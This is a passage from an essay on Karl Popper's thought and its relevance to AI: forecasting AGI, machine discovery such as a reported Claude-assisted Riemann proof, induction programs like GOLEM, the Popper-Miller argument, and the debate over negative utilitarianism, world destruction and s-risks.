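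Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the fullest reply. He pointed out that economic and technological development is unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet nobody concludes that governments should stop planning for it. Climate policy covers the next eighty years, and he thought the problem of dangerous AI was harder to forecast but not different in kind. Masrani answered that climate forecasts use physical laws such as the greenhouse effect, while AI forecasts use only trends. The difference is real but smaller than he suggested, because the temperature in 2100 also depends on how much carbon people emit, and so on future inventions in solar power and batteries. Climate scientists therefore make conditional forecasts, one for each path of emissions, which Popper allowed. AI forecasters can do the same, though they have nothing as solid as the physics of carbon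 dioxide for predicting what a machine will be able to do with more computing power.

Others on the forum argued more simply that people constantly predict things that depend on what they don't know, and do better than chance. A woman can usually guess what her brother will order in a restaurant before either of them has seen the menu. Someone can give a dangerous invention a 10 per cent chance of appearing within thirty years without knowing how it would work. This seems enough to answer the claim that such forecasts are impossible. The charge of historicism is also hard to sustain against people trying to prevent a catastrophe, since they must think the future is still open.

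Using rough probabilities doesn't fix the arithmetic, however. Suppose a donation lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. It would save 100,000 lives on average under the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates and 10³⁶ under the largest. Nobody can test which estimate is closer to the truth, and the choice between them affects the result far more than anything a donor could check.

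Masrani gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" (AGI is a machine with general intelligence like a person's) as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. He also mocked the assumption that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, was a step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2. Language models have since improved enormously, and people who extended the trend came closer to the truth than he did. Popper's distinction still applies, because a trend that has lasted six more years can still stop.

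### Interesting truths and dull ones

Popper also doubted that machines could make discoveries. In a passage from about 1957, which McMullin quotes, he allowed that a calculator might produce theorems and tell proofs from non-proofs, but he thought it would not distinguish an ingenious proof from a dull one. Its output would be "like a sea of truisms" with a few particles of gold in it, and picking these out might be as hard as finding them without the machine, and more boring. Only people, who have problems, could give its results significance. This follows from critical rationalism, which holds that inquiry starts from a problem and never from a collection of facts.

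The passage fairly describes a program that derives every consequence of its axioms, but it does not fit what machines do now. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The possible deductions multiply at every step, so no program could reach a proof like this by listing them all. Finding a long proof requires repeated judgements about which intermediate results are worth having. Alpöge supplied some of that judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him on guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

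Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured a similar kind of judgement in *TasteVal*. They gave the model Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same separate coding program ran every experiment. The model used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Choosing experiments well requires judging which results will be informative, so a machine that does this is separating valuable findings from truisms.

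These two cases are weaker evidence against Popper's remark about problems. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis, generations of mathematicians made it important, and Jaffe and Sherburn set the eight tasks. Neither case tests whether a machine can find a problem worth solving, but Popper's own theory suggests how a machine might do so. In his formula, solving a problem leads to a new and deeper one, and a machine that can judge which lemma would help with a proof already chooses smaller problems that help solve a larger one.

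The physicist David Deutsch accepts Popper's theory of knowledge but rejects his view of machines. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch 2019) follows Popper in treating scientific theories as bold conjectures. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* reports that Deutsch also thinks the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence is possible. His reason is that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process, and a brain is a physical process. Popper, as an interactionist, would have denied that last step. Without interactionism, nothing in critical rationalism counts against a machine that makes conjectures.

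Deutsch thought that building a machine that creates explanations would take a philosophical breakthrough about how people create them, and that using rewards to steer a program towards set goals was the wrong approach. Yet developers train today's language models partly by rewarding successful answers, and these models have produced new mathematics. He could reply that a computer can check a proof against a fixed standard, but nobody has such a standard for a new explanation in physics. Choosing experiments falls somewhere between proofs and explanations in this respect.

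### Machines that learn from data

Popper also denied that anyone, human or machine, learns by induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. The biologist John F. Allen concluded from this that there is no "induction machine" and that looking for one wastes money. Donald Gillies, who began his career as a graduate student in Popper's department, disagreed with Allen in *Popper and computer induction* (2001). He had already argued the opposite in his book *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Method* (1996), citing programs that found rules in data.

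In 1992 Stephen Muggleton and two colleagues used one of these programs, GOLEM, to predict which parts of a protein coil into a helix. They gave it twelve proteins of known structure, along with chemical facts about amino acids. GOLEM took pairs of positions inside helices, worked out the most specific description that fitted both, and kept the descriptions that covered many helical positions and few non-helical ones. On four proteins outside the original twelve, its rules were right about 81 per cent of the time.

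A follower of Popper can say that GOLEM guessed and eliminated errors like any scientist, since it threw out the generalisations that failed. In a lecture of 1953, Popper allowed that an induction machine might work in a simple artificial world, but said that its makers would have to decide beforehand what counted as similar and what sort of law it should look for. Muggleton's team made those decisions when they chose the chemical facts. Still, a mechanical procedure produced the rules from the examples, and no human being had guessed them. GOLEM therefore did induction in the sense of getting useful general rules from data. Its score of 81 per cent on four proteins does not settle whether it did the kind of induction Popper most wanted to refute, which is showing that the data make the rules probably true.

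Popper thought he finally had a proof, which Popper and Miller (1983) published in *Nature* as *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, commenting that it struck them both as pretty. The support that evidence e gives a hypothesis h is p(h|e) − p(h), the probability of h given e minus the probability of h before the evidence. Any hypothesis h is equivalent to two statements taken together, "h or e" and "h or not-e". At least one of these must be true, so the probability that both are true is the sum of their probabilities minus 1. This holds before and after the evidence comes in, so the 1s cancel in the subtraction, and the support for h equals the support for "h or e" plus the support for "h or not-e".

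Now "h or e" follows from e, so the evidence raises its probability to 1. The support for the other statement works out as

−(1 − p(h|e)) × (1 − p(e)),

which is never positive. For a fair die, let h be "six" and e be "even".

| Statement | Rolls that make it true | Probability at first | Probability given "even" | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| six or even | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
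| six or not even | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The sum is correct, since 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Popper and Miller took "h or e" to be the part of the hypothesis that the evidence already contains, and "h or not-e" to be the part that goes beyond it. On that reading, all positive support is deductive, and evidence either counts against what a hypothesis adds to it or, at best, leaves the probability of that addition unchanged.

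Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* identifies the disputed premise, which is that "h or not-e" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Nobody disputes the algebra. Suppose the hypothesis is that the roll is even and above three. Most people would say that what it adds to "even" is "above three", and learning that the roll is even raises the probability of "above three" from 1/2 to 2/3. Popper and Miller would reject this because "above three" and "even" overlap in content, since both imply that the roll is neither one nor three. They counted a statement as going beyond the evidence only if it shared no consequences with the evidence except logical truths.

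That is a much stricter demand than people usually make of induction. Someone who has seen a hundred white swans wants to know whether the next one will be white, which the evidence does not imply. If she began by treating every proportion of white swans as equally likely, a rule that goes back to Laplace raises the probability from 1/2 to 101/102. Given that starting assumption, which Popper could fairly call a guess, the evidence supports a prediction about a swan she has not seen, and the 1983 proof does not rule this out.

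Statisticians are still responding to Popper and Miller's proof. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) accepts that the ordinary probability of "h or not-e" never rises when e is observed, and counts this as a defect. It replaces the single probability with a method that can give a statement a lower bound of support, and shows that for some hypotheses this bound rises where the ordinary probability falls. This replacement is unnecessary for anyone who rejects Popper and Miller's premise.

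## The footnotes on suffering and what was built on them

Popper directed his attack on historicism at people who accepted present misery for the sake of a promised future. In two endnotes to *The Open Society*, he set out what politics should aim for instead. He explained in the preface that he had put the more specialised matters in the notes to keep the main text as simple as possible.

### What Popper wrote

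Note 6 to chapter 5 lists what Popper considered the main principles of a humane and egalitarian ethics. The first two, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, are tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant and does not spread intolerance, and the recognition that all moral urgency comes from the urgency of suffering. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and Popper proposed replacing their formula with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He called this one of the fundamental principles of public policy, "admittedly not the only one". A third principle is resistance to tyranny, meaning that laws and institutions should protect the other two so that nobody depends on the kindness of those in power.

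His main reason, given in note 2 to chapter 9, is that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a man happier who is already doing well. Popper also denied that pain and pleasure lie on a single scale where enough of one always cancels the other. He thought that pain could not be outweighed by pleasure, and "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". When some suffering is unavoidable, as in a famine, he wanted people to share it as equally as possible.

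He also had political reasons. In *Utopia and Violence*, he argued that people with rival pictures of the ideal society have no rational way to settle their dispute, and so tend to end up fighting. He believed they agree much more easily about evils. *Karl Popper: Political Philosophy*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his explanation that new kinds of happiness are "theoretical, unreal things", whereas everyone knows misery from experience. He also feared that rulers who set out to maximise happiness would impose their own idea of it and become benevolent dictators. He thought the state should fight avoidable misery and leave happiness mostly to private initiative.

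Popper revised the book several times, and the wording of the notes varies. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("Different versions of negative utilitarianism"), cites the 1945 edition for the claims that suffering and happiness are not symmetrical and that pleasure cannot outweigh pain. The formula about avoidable suffering dates from the 1952 edition or earlier, since an early critic quoted it from that edition. Another sentence circulates in two versions. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a page on utilitarianism.com that gives 1952 as its date, quotes Popper as calling the happiness principle "fundamentally wrong" on a point that is "not one for rational argument". In the Quotewise version, the principle is "wrong" and the point is "not completely decidable by rational argument". The milder wording fits critical rationalism better because it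 leaves room to argue about ethics without expecting a proof.

### Reform by small steps

Reformers can use the principle about suffering to decide which problems to take up first. To address those problems, Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", or small, reversible reforms aimed at definite evils such as poverty, unemployment or disease. For example, a city that wants to reduce lead poisoning in children can replace the water pipes in one district, test the children's blood, and correct the plan before digging up the next street. If the city rebuilt its pipes, housing and schools in the same year and the children's health improved, nobody could tell which change had helped.

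Popper contrasted this with utopian engineering, which remodels a whole society according to a blueprint. Large changes have many effects that no one foresaw, so the planners end up improvising. They also need a great deal of power to carry out the plan, which makes people afraid to criticise it, and the planners stop hearing about their mistakes. When people do not behave as the blueprint requires, the planners are tempted to remould them.

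A piecemeal reformer can let officials intervene case by case or pass laws that limit what anyone may do. According to *The Open Society*, a UCL Press account of Popper's book of the same name, he preferred laws because intervention by officials risks making the state more powerful. His principle about tyranny rests on the same distrust of benevolent rulers.

Piecemeal reforms are not always easy to identify. While writing the book, Popper regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, but he later changed his mind. His aim can also conflict with his method. The utilitarianism.com page points out that ending suffering throughout the living world would take a global programme of bioengineering, an extremely utopian project. But Popper asked only for the least *avoidable* suffering, and he thought that people learn what they can avoid by trying one reform at a time.

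### The ruler with a painless weapon

The best-known objection came from the philosopher Ninian Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (R. N. Smart, 1958). He imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler does not use it, the people now alive will certainly suffer somewhat before they die. Using it therefore reduces suffering, so on Popper's formula, taken by itself, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought such an act plainly wicked.

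Some invented numbers show where this rule parts company with classical utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness and seeks the largest result.

| What the ruler does | Future happiness | Future suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Cures a painful disease | 105 | 20 | 85 |
| Puts on entertainments, at the cost of overworking some people | 140 | 35 | 105 |
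| Uses the weapon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian chooses the entertainments. Someone who only minimises suffering has to use the weapon if there is one. Otherwise she cures the disease, which is the kind of policy Popper had in mind.

Smart found the same problem on a smaller scale. Under the principle, a painless murder would benefit the victim, and his friends would be irrational to mourn him. Murder might still cause fear and disorder, but the state could prevent that by licensing it. Even a painful murder could be justified, because most people will suffer more from future toothache and illness than from the brief misery of a stiletto in the back.

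Smart admitted that the example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, who had two other principles and could call the ruler intolerant or tyrannical. Smart replied that these principles are not basic, since tyranny is wrong only because it leads to misery in the long run, and after the explosion there would be no long run. He also argued that they conflict with the principle about suffering in this case, and that anyone who takes that principle seriously should let it override them.

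In his second answer, Smart assumes what he needed to show. People can take promises seriously and still break one to save a life, and Popper never said that the principle about suffering outranks the others. His principle about tyranny also fits the case closely, since the ruler decides alone, out of kindness, for everybody. Smart's first answer is harder to dismiss. Popper had written that *all* moral urgency comes from suffering, so it is unclear what could be urgently wrong with a tyrant who causes none. Popper also gave no method for settling conflicts between his principles, which a moral theory needs even if a politician can perhaps manage without one.

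Ninian Smart's brother, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that charity should prevent us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in Ninian's sense, and that if Popper had been one, he would have been a "singularly muddle headed" one. Popper's remark about famine supports J. J. C. Smart's interpretation. If ten units of hunger are unavoidable, a rule that counts only the total ranks one person bearing all ten equally with ten people bearing one each, but Popper did not consider these outcomes equal.

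Ninian Smart coined the term "negative utilitarianism" to attack the view. The utilitarianism.com page wrongly credits Popper with the name, as does the Internet Encyclopedia article, which says that he "dubbed" his view negative utilitarianism.

### Weaker ways of giving suffering priority

Fricke asked whether a more moderate rule could keep what was attractive in Popper's footnotes. The mildest version is only that relieving pain is usually a more efficient way to help than creating pleasure. Classical utilitarians can accept this as practical advice, so it isn't a rival to their theory.

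A stronger version gives suffering extra weight. If each unit of suffering in the table above counts three times, curing the disease scores 45, the entertainments 35, doing nothing 10 and the weapon 0. This is very close to what Popper wanted. But if the weight rises above 5.25, the weapon scores highest again, and it is hard to see what could determine the right weight. Fricke pointed out that we compare pleasures with pains by asking what people would choose. Someone who runs through cold rain to see a film has decided that the film is worth it. Multiplying her discomfort by three implies that she misjudged it by exactly that factor, which Fricke thought a very strange kind of error to attribute to anyone.

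Popper objected most strongly to letting one person's pleasure offset another's pain, so Fricke tried a rule that lets a person's happiness offset their own suffering but not anyone else's. The rule is to minimise the suffering left over. He tested it on an example with two people in three possible worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's happiness and suffering | 2 and 5 | 4 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
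| Second person's happiness and suffering | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| Total happiness minus total suffering | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total suffering | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Suffering left over | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Classical utilitarians prefer World 3, where the second person's pleasures make up for the first person's misery. A rule that counts only suffering selects World 1, although the first person is better off on balance in World 2. Fricke's rule selects World 2. It also no longer requires anyone to kill people whose lives are worth living to them, unless that is the only way to ease a wretched life. In that case, it would require killing any number of happy people to ease one such life slightly.

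Fricke concluded that no rule about pleasure and pain would work, and turned to preferences. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige had proposed minimising the number and strength of unfulfilled preferences. Most people strongly want to go on living, so this rule gives a good reason not to kill them. But every child will have some unfulfilled wishes, so the rule also implies that it is always better, for the child's own sake, not to have the child. Fricke therefore counted only the preferences that we leave unfulfilled when we could have fulfilled them. Under this rule, parents do not wrong a child by having it, provided its life is worth living and they do what they reasonably can for it.

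Fricke thought that utilitarians should adopt some theory of this kind. He admitted that it had moved far from Popper, because it again allows people to make one person suffer if that satisfies stronger preferences in others. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) similarly replaces suffering with frustrated needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

### Whether classical utilitarians escape the objection

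Other writers have defended the original rule. Watkins, Popper's former student, replied to R. N. Smart that life might evolve again after the explosion, so the ruler would have to destroy the possibility of life, which no one can do. J. J. C. Smart answered that a few hundred million years without pain would still be a considerable improvement by the rule's own standard. Others say that any real attempt would fail and cause terrible suffering. That is surely true and gives a negative utilitarian good reason not to try, but R. N. Smart had assumed a weapon that works.

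*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) argues that classical utilitarians face the same objection in a form at least as bad. Suppose the ruler can kill everyone painlessly and replace them with new beings, perhaps sentient machines, whose future contains 200 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. The balance of 160 is better than any in the first table, so a classical utilitarian must approve. A negative utilitarian must prefer doing nothing, which leads to only 30 units of suffering. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who wrote warmly of a future in which people have made way for better successors and every star is a "blissful robot". Tännsjö was describing replacement in general, not mass killing, but classical utilitarianism gives no basic reason to prefer the gentler method if both have the same result.

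Classical utilitarians would also have to use the simple weapon if the future held more suffering than happiness. Knutsson thinks suffering already outweighs happiness in the world once animals are included. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7. For chickens raised for meat, one expert gave 3 and the other −8. Anyone adding up the world's welfare would therefore be starting from very uncertain figures.

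Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is easier to justify than killing to make room for happier beings. The comparison is fair, although the officer is usually protecting people other than the one she shoots. His argument works against those who reject the negative rule because of the weapon and then adopt the classical rule. It doesn't help a negative utilitarian answer someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed. Popper's principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny put him closer to that position than to either kind of utilitarianism.

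### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Philosophers now use "suffering-focused ethics" for the wider family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Happiness, fairness or rights also matter in some of these views. In one of them, ordinary pains and pleasures can balance each other, but no amount of pleasure makes up for the most extreme suffering.

Popper's early influence is easy to trace. Ninian Smart took the formula from the notes, and Watkins and H. B. Acton debated it at a symposium in 1963. Both rejected the extreme rule, but according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian". Similar ideas also arose elsewhere. In 1955, three years before Smart, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the world-destruction argument as a problem for his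 own theory that no good can make up for certain evils. Buddhists had put suffering at the centre of their ethics more than two thousand years earlier.

Many later authors cite Popper as a forerunner, which is weaker evidence of influence. Van den Berg, in *Victims as the Central Focus of Ethics*, opens with the passage about asymmetry and then includes animals, which the passage does not mention. Blaive quotes the lines about avoidable suffering and famine in a chapter about lockdowns. Authors who quote Popper this way found his words apt, but they might have reached the same views without them.

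Some people with suffering-focused views work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued in 2016 that a civilisation spreading into space might take suffering with it, and that preventing this deserved much more attention. Artificial minds are a particular worry because software is easy to copy. If one program could suffer, someone might run a million copies of it without realising this. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

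None of this depends on Popper's notes. He would have seen no danger in the machines, because he held that computers have no experiences. His doubts about long-range forecasts, which his followers used to argue against longtermism, also apply to s-risks, and he wanted policy to start from misery that people can already see. But when he gave his reason for helping those who suffer, he did not mention what they are made of. Someone who accepts that reason and thinks machines might come to feel pain has grounds for caution about building them.

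### An oath for scientists

Popper returned to the prevention of harm in a 1968 address, "The Moral Responsibility of the Scientist". He suggested adapting the Hippocratic oath for students of science. They would promise to seek the truth and to respect their teachers and the community of researchers they were joining. Their loyalty to mankind would come before both promises, just as a doctor's first loyalty is to the patient. They would also keep trying to foresee and guard against any danger or misuse of their results, even if they did not want those results applied. This does not require predicting the growth of knowledge, which Popper argued nobody can do. A chemist who has made a new poison can see what someone could do with it without predicting next year's chemistry.
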